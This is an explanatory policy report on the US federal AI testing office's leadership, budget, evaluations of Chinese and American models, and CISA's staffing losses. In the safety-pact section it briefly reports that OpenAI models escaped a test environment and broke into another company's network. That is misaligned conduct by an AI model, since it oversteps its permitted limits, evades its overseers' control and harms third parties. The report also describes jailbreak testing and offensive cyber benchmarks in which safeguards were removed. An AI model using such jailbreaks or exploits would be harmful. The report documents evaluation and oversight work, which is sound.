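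In December 2025 the office was recruiting software engineers, AI researchers, biologists, and specialists in cybersecurity and measurement to work in San Francisco and Washington. It offered federal jobs, guest research posts and collaborations with nonprofits. Guest researchers can bring in scarce skills quickly, but they may take what they have learned with them when they leave. The number of people the office hired is not public.

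NIST publishes no headcount for the office either. The closest available figure is Transformer's report that Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times as many staff. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, the office's budget of roughly $15 million for fiscal 2026 would pay for at most about 43 people, if it spent nothing on computing or contractors. The real number on its payroll is probably lower, though staff on loan from other agencies would not count against the budget. AISI had at most a few dozen staff in 2024, so the office may be about the same size now, but the budget estimate cannot show whether it has grown or shrunk since then.

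### Three leaders between April and July 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a well-regarded former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. The White House removed Burns four days later, and Transformer reports that the administration's hostility toward Anthropic was part of the reason. An office that tests the most advanced models benefits from a director who has helped build them. Most people with that experience have worked for one of a few companies, so very few candidates would remain if the White House ruled out anyone who had worked at a company it dislikes.

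Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment "was always intended to be temporary". If so, the office has had no leader who was meant to stay since Burns left. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had been sworn in as director of NIST on June 30, became the office's acting director.

The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It had still not done so by November 8, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. An acting director can keep tests running, but Raman also has to manage NIST's laboratories. Specialists considering a job offer may also want to know who will be in charge in six months.

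### The third name and the move toward the White House

The third name came from President Donald Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", which agencies began to follow at the end of September 2026. NIST's general page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), and NIST last edited it on September 30. In October the State Department ordered staff to use the term in emails, speeches and official titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). The new name is therefore weak evidence that the office's work has changed, and it does not mean that the office tests only systems more capable than people.

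Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, whose four leaders include Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Andrew Ferguson of the FTC and Scott Kupor of OPM. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the group has no legal authority. On October 12, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The three would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISSI about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal.

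The Associated Press later described a looser arrangement, in which the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. The Information cited a White House official who defended the move, while the Associated Press spoke to two former officials. Since sources with different interests gave overlapping accounts, senior staff probably do now answer to the White House in some form, but it is unclear how binding the arrangement is.

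Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that technology companies dislike, and they have some grounds. The White House had already removed one director, and Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped the office from publishing its model assessments. But both happened while the office was inside NIST, under the Commerce Department, so that placement had given it little protection.

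The White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with Commerce showed that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions are made. Transformer's July account supports part of that argument. The office had tested Anthropic's most advanced models before the administration restricted access to them, but its results seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among the president's advisers. Closer ties could also bring the office more money. Kratsios has told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

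Close political ties do not have to make a testing office less willing to report problems. OpenAI and Anthropic have both credited Britain's AI Security Institute with finding flaws in their models, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. But the officials who could give CAISSI's findings more weight could also keep them private, and no law guarantees CAISSI a permanent director or the right to publish.

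### The budget and the comparison with Britain

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the office for fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, 2026. A $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to agencies' technology, added about $5 million in each of fiscal 2025 and 2026. The office therefore had about $15 million for 2026, or less than $1 million for each of its seventeen assignments.

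Transformer reports that Britain's institute has almost six times as much money as CAISSI, while ABC News reports that CAISSI gets about one-eighth of the British budget. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer counts the loan, which brings CAISSI's budget to $15 million, while the Associated Press leaves it out and uses $10 million. A British budget of around $85 million would fit both reports.

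The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts the British institute's funding at about ten times CAISI's. It compares the British institute's initial £100 million (about $125 million) with CAISI's $10 million a year, but initial funding is a poor guide to an annual budget. The Institute for Progress makes the gap look larger, calculating that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of government spending. That is not a sensible target, because testing a model costs about the same whatever the size of the country's budget.

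The loan ran only through September 2026. In November the Associated Press still put the office's allocation at $10 million a year. Unless something has replaced the loan, the office has a third less to spend in fiscal 2027 than in fiscal 2026.

### Proposals to fund the office and fix it in law

For fiscal 2027 the White House asked Congress for $27 million, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of advanced systems, work on Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The Institute for Progress estimates that a similar amount, $26 million a year, would fund a "limited" office that could run basic tests but would have little time for industry or foreign partners. It puts the cost of carrying out all of the assignments at $84 million. It based its estimates on conversations with organizations that evaluate AI and on staffing at the British institute.

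The Federation of American Scientists proposes a more ambitious center that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run and another $155 million to $275 million to set up. The setup cost reflects a proposed computing facility secure enough to hold companies' model weights, which foreign intelligence services would try to steal. The Institute for Progress budgets far less for computing, at 8 percent of staff and overhead costs. The choice between the two plans depends largely on whether the government needs to run companies' models on its own machines.

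Commerce could provide some of this money without waiting for Congress. NIST's main laboratory account holds about $1.1 billion, and the Institute for Progress estimates that managers can redirect roughly 70 percent of it. An $84 million budget would use about 11 percent of that portion, but the money would come from laboratories that have already lost many staff.

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish the office in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize up to $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The bill would also make the office harder to abolish, and it calls for a study of whether to move it out of NIST.

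Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment that would have lifted the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the office could hire. Transformer's sources said the figure was lower because House rules did not let the bill exceed a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

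The $100 million figure also appears in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft would move the office out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license the independent organizations that audit AI developers. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. The draft would also override many state AI laws. By July, objections to that section from most Democrats had left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

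Increasing the office's funding has support across party lines and in industry. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase it, and *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in the free-market Manhattan Institute's magazine City Journal, argues that the office has the right focus but too little capacity.

Obernolte's bill does not appear to have become law by late November 2026. It would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but the office still called itself CAISSI on November 24, when it asked for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

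## Test reports and decisions: what federal model evaluation achieved

By May 2026 the office that became CAISSI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including some still-unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It has published only a few of the evaluations. Its findings seem to have had little effect on the government's decision to restrict access to two American models in June 2026.

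### From agreement to report

An evaluation of an American model depends on a voluntary agreement with its developer. AISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover joint research and tests before and after a model's release. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's agreement with CAISI and another, announced at the same time, with Britain's AI Security Institute.

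Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put speed first. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the administration did not disclose the agreements' terms or any controls it might impose after a bad result. Transformer reported that later in May the Commerce Department removed a section about the agreements from its website and did not explain why.

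Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with some or all of its safeguards removed. If a model refuses to attack a test network, the testers cannot tell whether it could have succeeded. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. Some testing can take place in classified facilities.

The testers then give the model a set of tasks. To compare models fairly, they run each one with the same supporting software and limit how much text it can process. They still have to interpret the scores, because a model may fail because the question was flawed, or succeed by trying every possible answer. The Institute for Progress notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether either happened.

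CAISI can share its findings with the developer, who decides whether to change anything. CAISI does not have to publish the findings, and it rarely does for American models. The model assessments on NIST's list since the June 2025 renaming all concern Chinese models. One likely reason is that most of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download and test them without the company's consent.

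The total of 40 is hard to interpret because NIST does not say what counts as an evaluation. A quick check of one ability may count the same as weeks of work on an unreleased model. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were about 20 months old in May 2026, which suggests roughly two evaluations a month.

### Published tests of Chinese models

CAISI's first large public evaluation, in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests,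 compared with 8 percent for the American models. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates".

The next DeepSeek report gave the administration less to celebrate. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
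| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Advanced high school mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |

CAISI combined the scores with a method from educational testing. The method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ converts any number into a probability, and the chance is 50 percent when θ equals δ. On CAISI's scale, V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, and each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

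CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and kept PortBench private, so developers could not train their models on it. But the estimate also depends on the mix of tasks. CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, and V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but fell far behind in programming.

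CAISI also found that V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In the 2025 report, an American model had been cheaper. The testers published a result that undercut part of Lutnick's message, which is some evidence that they were not choosing findings to please him.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a model from another Chinese company. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measures how close it gets to turning each one into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, compared with 38 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

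These scores probably understate how useful GLM-5.2 would be to an attacker compared with the American models. CAISI had turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but those safeguards remain on in the public versions. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions, but it did not refuse any of ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack. Anyone who downloads it can also remove its safeguards. CAISI judged its cyber ability to be on par with that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

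CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, within a week of its release and before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

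The joint report gives GLM-5.2 24 percent on ExploitBench, while CAISI had given it 21 percent two weeks earlier. The difference is about three times CAISI's earlier margin of error, so small gaps between models in these reports may not mean much. The gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models is much larger. On average, the American models took full control of the target software on 20 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, and Kimi K3 did so on none.

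### The halt in publication

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. It made the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, but not CAISI, responsible for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, pointed out that CISA had by then lost a third of its staff.

A week later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He supported the NSA's role in testing but argued that published results help companies and outside researchers, and help businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

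CAISI continued to publish some work despite the pause. It released its GLM-5.2 findings on July 17 (CAISI, 2026), the Kimi K3 assessment six days later, and a page on GLM-5.3 after that model appeared in August. In the autumn it issued guidance on testing. The ABC News report in November that the office had "stopped publishing its research" therefore overstated the pause. Officials may have exempted Chinese models or relaxed the instruction after a few weeks. Either way, the public still has almost no federal test results for American models, except as comparisons in reports on Chinese ones.

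A detailed account of how an unreleased model breaks into a network could help attackers, and developers might share less with CAISI if they expected it to publish what they shared. These are reasons to keep some results secret, but not all of them. Britain's institute published its cyber tests of GPT-5.5 and reported that the model was among the strongest it had tested, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

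On August 13, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick why the administration had blocked the reports and removed the page about testing agreements. Khanna also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. The 2025 DeepSeek report included such a test and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models did.

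The reports on V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no results from propaganda tests. The June pause cannot explain why CAISI stopped reporting them, because it published the V4 report on May 1. The AI Action Plan asked CAISI to publish this work only "as appropriate", so CAISI could drop the topic without breaking a rule. The public record does not show whether CAISI stopped testing for propaganda or only stopped publishing the results.

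### The controls on Mythos and Fable

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. This account comes from an August 3 letter by five Democratic U.S. senators (2026).

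The order's legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department require licenses for sensitive technology. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a June 18 letter to Lutnick, described the order as a significant new use of that power. The government did not disclose its security concern at the time, but the senators write that it later described the problem as a narrow jailbreak.

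Anthropic and the department negotiated in private for 18 days. On June 26 the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Also on June 26, OpenAI limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration. Officials later approved a wider release.

Commerce issued the order, but Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick apparently had less influence. According to Transformer, Politico's list of officials in the early discussions included the national cyber director and the head of export controls at Commerce, but nobody from CAISI.

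CAISI appears to have tested the restricted model a few days before Anthropic took it offline, and its director, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials on the Monday after the administration's first discussions. Those meetings may have helped settle the dispute, but Transformer credits the reopening of access to Bessent and Wiles, who pressed Commerce to work with the company.

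This version relies partly on anonymous sources, and Transformer's article argues for a stronger CAISI. An outsider would also struggle to notice a test result that officials used privately. But the form of the restriction supports Transformer's view that technical findings were not central. Export control law allowed officials to limit access by nationality, but this would not have contained the problem, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American user as for a foreign one.

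CAISI had a way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. For its GLM-5.2 report, it tried 30 public jailbreaks on 30 malicious cyber requests, then measured how much useful detail the answers contained. The most effective jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. The same test on Fable or Mythos could have shown whether the reported jailbreak gave attackers useful detail or only vague answers. CAISI may have run this test, but neither it nor the Commerce Department has published any results.

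The five senators asked the administration to explain how it distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, which officials make that judgment, and how a company can challenge it. They also asked what legal authority officials rely on when they informally request changes to a model. That last question is relevant to the GPT-5.6 case because OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose every user of two of its models overnight, so it had good reason to accept a request whether or not the government could have enforced it.

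The senators wrote a few days after a deadline for setting up the voluntary review process, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity* (2026). They gave the administration 30 days to reply. In November the White House still did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the testing office.

### Credit in the developers' system cards

A system card is a developer's public report on a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that Britain's AI Security Institute discovered and none that CAISI discovered.

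That is the clearest available sign that the British institute did more to improve these models, but it is not conclusive. Developers choose what to put in their cards, and they could not credit CAISI publicly for a classified finding. The two institutes also share research, so some of the work credited to the British institute could be American. CAISI may also have spent more of its time measuring what models could do than looking for ways around their safeguards. NIST says its agreements lead to voluntary product improvements but gives no examples in its May announcement.

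### Why the findings had little influence

A shortage of staff explains the system cards fairly well, since finding a new weakness takes many attempts by skilled people, and Britain's institute has far more staff and money than CAISI. The shortage does not explain the June decisions, because CAISI had apparently tested the model in time and officials already had its report.

CAISI also lacks legal authority. Developers do not have to submit models or fix the problems its testers find, and officials do not have to consult the testers before restricting a model. But Britain's institute has no direct regulatory power either, and according to Transformer it has more influence across its government. The Commerce Department had the power to take two models off the market within hours, but no rule connected that power to the test results produced elsewhere in the department.

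The evidence of political choice is strongest in the summer of 2026. The White House had removed CAISI's director in April, officials paused its reports in June, and the new order gave the classified tests to other agencies. None of these steps saved much money or required a change in the law. The administration could reply that the NSA knows more about cyberattacks and can better protect secrets. That is a reasonable argument for involving the NSA, but a weaker one for leaving out CAISI, which already had agreements with the developers and experience testing their models.

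Political choice therefore seems to be the main reason CAISI had limited influence on the June decisions, while its small staff probably limited what it could offer developers. CAISI was also easy to ignore because it lacked legal authority. A comparison with Britain cannot fully separate these causes, because Britain's institute has both more money and closer ties to its government. The 2025 staff cuts explain relatively little, since the dismissals at NIST probably removed few CAISI researchers.

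Transformer also reported that CAISI was expected to play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards the White House was developing. CAISI's influence could grow if those standards require officials to consider its results.

### The September 2026 safety pact

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network, according to the senators' letter. After this and similar incidents, Trump asked leading AI companies in September to join a voluntary safety pact and undertake "tremendous self-policing". By November 8 the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, ABC News reported.

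A monitor would need more than the tests CAISI already runs. Testing a finished model shows what it can do, but the July incident happened inside a company during development. To check whether a developer is preventing or reporting such incidents, the government would need access to the developer's internal records and people who can interpret them. CAISI's agreements might allow some of this access, but their terms are not public.

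The Super Intelligence Force could take on the job, but without legal authority it could not make companies hand over their records. The FTC can demand documents, as it did from Anthropic and OpenAI in October, and could act if a company misled the public about its safety practices. It would have more difficulty enforcing a private promise to the president.

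## Operating record: CISA and federal cyber defense

The June 2026 order that gave CISA part of the classified testing of AI models also directed the agency to help strengthen the country's defenses against AI-driven attacks. Acting director Nick Andersen expected this to change the minimum skills CISA needed in new employees, MeriTalk reported.

### What CISA does

CISA watches the networks of civilian federal agencies for intruders. One of its programs supplies the agencies with monitoring tools, which GAO reviews periodically. CISA also keeps a catalog of flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and agencies must fix each one by a deadline. It issues binding directives for broader problems. One from February 2026 dealt with firewalls, routers and similar devices that manufacturers no longer update, which give attackers an easy way into a network.

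CISA has much less power over companies, states and cities than over federal agencies. It sends them warnings, scans their systems for flaws and, if they ask, tests their defenses by trying to break in. This work depends on people at a water utility, for example, knowing whom to call at CISA and trusting that person enough to admit a weakness.

The agency also advises on AI security. Its chief AI officer, Lisa Einstein, resigned in February 2025, and two leaders of its "Secure by Design" campaign, which urged companies to build safer software, left that spring, according to Axios' *One-third of top U.S. cyber force has left since Trump took office* (2025).

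### From 3,300 employees to about 2,200

CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk. Madhu Gottumukkala, then the acting director, told Congress in February 2026 that the agency had 2,341 employees (Gottumukkala (2026), in *Testimony of Madhu Gottumukkala*). Staffing fell further during a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security that year. Circuit Magazine put it at about 2,200 in August, a third less than in January 2025.

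This loss is barely visible in the department's totals. Homeland Security shrank by only 0.9 percent in 2025, from 231,337 employees to 229,342, according to GAO, because it hired almost as many people as it lost. CISA had about one in 70 of the department's employees, so even closing it would barely have changed the total.

Most of the staff who left CISA left before any layoffs. In April 2025 a source described plans to remove about 1,300 people (Temple-Raston and Smalley, *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA*, 2025). By early June about 1,000 had gone, more than 600 of them through the Department of Homeland Security's second round of offers to leave (Cybersecurity Dive, *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*, 2025). Some employees thought so many had accepted that the agency might not need layoffs.

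The losses varied widely between teams. They are best documented among the staff who support chemical plants, whom GAO counted in *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report. Its figures exclude people who were on paid leave before their resignations took effect. The other figures come from employees who spoke anonymously to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication.

| Group | Before the cuts | After | Change | Source |
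|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Division | about 1,100 | about 800 to 900 (June 2025) | −18% to −27% | Cybersecurity Dive |
| Field cybersecurity advisers | about 164 | about 97 (June 2025) | −41% | Cybersecurity Dive |
| Stakeholder Engagement Division | 177 | 95 (early October 2025) | −46% | Cybersecurity Dive |
| Chemical security staff | 214 (September 2024) | 52 (September 2025) | −76% | GAO |

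The Cybersecurity Division, which monitors federal networks, lost the most people of any unit in the table but the smallest share of its staff. The dismissals of probationary employees also removed members of CISA's red team, according to Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that five of CISA's six operational divisions and six of its ten regional offices had lost top leaders by the end of May 2025. The agency has not had a Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. Gottumukkala, the acting director, moved to another Homeland Security job in February 2026, and Andersen took over.

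Transfers account for few of the losses. About 70 employees moved to other Homeland Security offices in a year, including a "handful" to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and about 30 moved into CISA, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA’s acting chief says 70 staff were reassigned to other DHS offices* (2026). The net loss of about 40 people is just over 1 percent of the January 2025 staff.

### Partnerships, field support and elections

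In March 2025 the administration ended the framework under which government and industry met to discuss threats to power, water, hospitals and other critical services. That froze the work of advisory councils run by CISA's Stakeholder Engagement Division. In October CISA sent layoff notices to most of the division's remaining staff, including those who coordinated with foreign governments. Cybersecurity Dive reported that international training projects had stopped and that a security executive in the oil and gas industry learned of the layoffs from its reporter.

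MeriTalk reported that CISA counted 54 layoffs in the division in a court filing and argued that a judge's order blocking layoffs during the shutdown did not protect those employees because unions did not represent them. The law that ended the shutdown then voided layoffs across the government, so these employees should have kept their jobs. The law did not restore the advisory councils. The administration proposed closing the division again in its 2027 budget.

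GAO's report on chemical plants gives the clearest account of how having fewer staff changed CISA's services. CISA officials told GAO that they had cut most on-site assessments, paused coordination with local and international partners, and reduced their help with cybersecurity incidents. By May 2026 they had also limited on-site penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system. The officials attributed these changes to the 2025 staff reductions or to limited resources.

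Companies told GAO they no longer knew whom to contact. One recalled that when a campfire spread to its perimeter fence, its contact at CISA brought together police, firefighters, social services and the railroad that owned the neighboring land. Without that person, the company would not have known whom to call. GAO interviewed only six companies and three trade associations, so their experience may not be typical, but CISA officials confirmed that veteran specialists had left.

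Some of the decline in chemical security has other causes. Congress let CISA's power to inspect high-risk plants expire in July 2023, so the former inspectors had already lost their original job. In February 2025, CISA finished drafting its first assessment since 2015 of risks to the chemical sector, but has not issued it because the administration is reviewing the Biden memorandum that required it.

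CISA also cut funding for the center that shares cyber warnings among states, according to ASIS International's *CISA’s Effectiveness Erodes*. Matishak and Smalley (2026) report in *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain* that the agency stayed largely in the background before the November 2026 midterm elections, though it still offered free vulnerability scans and ran a group for sharing threat information.

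Many contractors stopped working for CISA after it abruptly canceled their contracts, but no public total exists. GAO found that the savings from canceled contracts across Homeland Security were uncertain. FedScoop reported, for example, that the department's chief information officer partly ended a contract to which the department had already committed nearly $167 million, then spent more than $48 million on continuing work.

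### The argument about CISA's core mission

The administration argued that CISA had drifted from the job Congress gave it. A Homeland Security spokesperson said that under Biden the agency had focused on "censorship, branding and electioneering", and that the October layoffs would get it "back on mission", according to Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025). The censorship charge refers to CISA's work with technology companies against online misinformation during the 2020 election. Gottumukkala told Congress in February 2026 that the agency's work now matched its "original statutory purpose".

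The 2018 law that created CISA does not explicitly authorize the Stakeholder Engagement Division. The agency added more than 2,200 people between July 2021 and January 2025. Homeland Security's inspector general found that CISA received more than $138 million to retain people with specialized cyber skills but spread the bonuses too widely, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Wasted Federal Funds for Staffing, Watchdog Finds* (2025).

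However, the election program had only 14 people and the Stakeholder Engagement Division had 177, so closing both would account for fewer than 200 of the roughly 1,000 departures. Employees estimate that the Cybersecurity Division, which defends federal networks, lost about 200 to 300 people. That defense is central to the mission the administration says it is restoring. CISA also has a legal duty to do some outreach, because a law passed after 2018 makes it responsible for helping chemical plants and several other sectors manage risks, share information and recover from incidents.

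In January 2026 Gottumukkala told a House committee that "we have the staff that we need", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Republicans on the committee were less confident about his plans to reorganize, and one told him that any restructuring must involve Congress and strengthen CISA's ability to carry out its core mission (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)). But five months later, the new Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said CISA was "about half-staffed from what we need to be" (quoted in Smalley (2026), *CISA head says agency must change quickly*).

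### The CVE contract and the surge in flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly reported software flaw a number, so that vendors, researchers and hospitals can be sure they are discussing the same one. The nonprofit MITRE runs the list under a contract with CISA, and NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds details to the entries.

On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned that its funding to run the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months within about a day, and the list continued without interruption. Matt Hartman, then the second-ranking official in CISA's Cybersecurity Division, blamed contract administration and denied that the agency had run short of money. He left CISA the following month. If Hartman was right, the episode is weak evidence that budget cuts had harmed the list. It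 does show that a service used worldwide depended on a few federal employees renewing one contract on time.

By mid-November 2026, organizations had recorded more than 100,000 security flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

Attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, and that share has stayed steady. That is 1,400 flaws out of 100,000, compared with fewer than 700 out of the 2025 total. The number of flaws that need an urgent fix has therefore roughly doubled, and defenders have to find them in a much longer list. Andersen told Smalley that many infrastructure operators felt they were about to be "crushed and overwhelmed with vulnerabilities".

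CISA's catalog of exploited flaws is meant to help with this sorting. The agency added 257 entries between Trump's return to office and February 2026. That is far fewer than a 1.4 percent share implies, but CISA applies its own standard of evidence and lists only flaws for which it can recommend a fix. Readers therefore cannot tell from the count whether its analysts missed any.

CISA has a third fewer employees than before, and the number of recorded flaws has doubled, so there are about three times as many flaws per employee. This is only a rough measure of workload, since vendors fix most flaws without CISA's help. The agency will also have to handle more reports once it finishes a rule requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. It was still working on the rule in September 2026.

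### Incidents and the limits of a quiet record

CISA kept responding to major threats after the cuts. In 2025 it issued three emergency directives, which order agencies to act quickly on a serious danger. It issued one of them during the October shutdown, after the network equipment company F5 disclosed that government-backed hackers had stolen some of its source code. The directives don't show whether CISA responded as quickly or thoroughly as it had in 2024.

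CISA also had a serious security lapse. In May 2026 a security journalist reported that login keys for its cloud systems were openly available on the code-sharing site GitHub. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) suggested that the leak reflected a weaker security culture or poor management of contractors, and pointed to the loss of nearly 1,000 staff. They did not establish that the staff losses led to the leak, and a fully staffed agency can make the same mistake.

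The absence of widespread system failures, which Barbaccia pointed out, is weak evidence that federal networks are secure. Spies usually avoid disruption because they want to keep reading an agency's files unnoticed. A smaller monitoring team may also detect fewer intrusions. If a team once detected eight of ten intrusions and now detects five of fifteen, it would report fewer intrusions even though the actual number had risen by half.

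Serious breaches are also rare enough that a weakened defense could go a year without one by chance. Suppose the cuts doubled the chance of a disastrous breach in a given year from 20 to 40 percent. The government would still have a 60 percent chance of avoiding one that year. A bad year would be equally hard to attribute to the cuts, because attackers now have better AI tools.

The time agencies take to fix exploited flaws, or to discover intrusions, would be better evidence. Another possible test is whether a program that warns organizations of ransomware attacks has declined since the departure of David Stern, its driving force (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). Fewer or slower warnings could reveal harm before a hospital lost its data, though fewer warnings could also mean fewer attacks.

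In August 2026 five House Democrats asked GAO to study how the cuts had changed CISA's programs, writing that "little is known" about their effects (Office of Rep. James Walkinshaw (2026)).

### Hiring plans and the 2027 budget

Andersen announced plans in March 2026 to hire more than 300 people. In June Mullin raised the target to about 600 but said rebuilding would take roughly 12 months after the Senate confirmed a director, according to MeriTalk. By September the agency had about 250 recruits waiting for security clearances and was setting up a new structure for working with industry, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). If all 250 start work and nobody else leaves, CISA will have replaced about a quarter of the people it lost.

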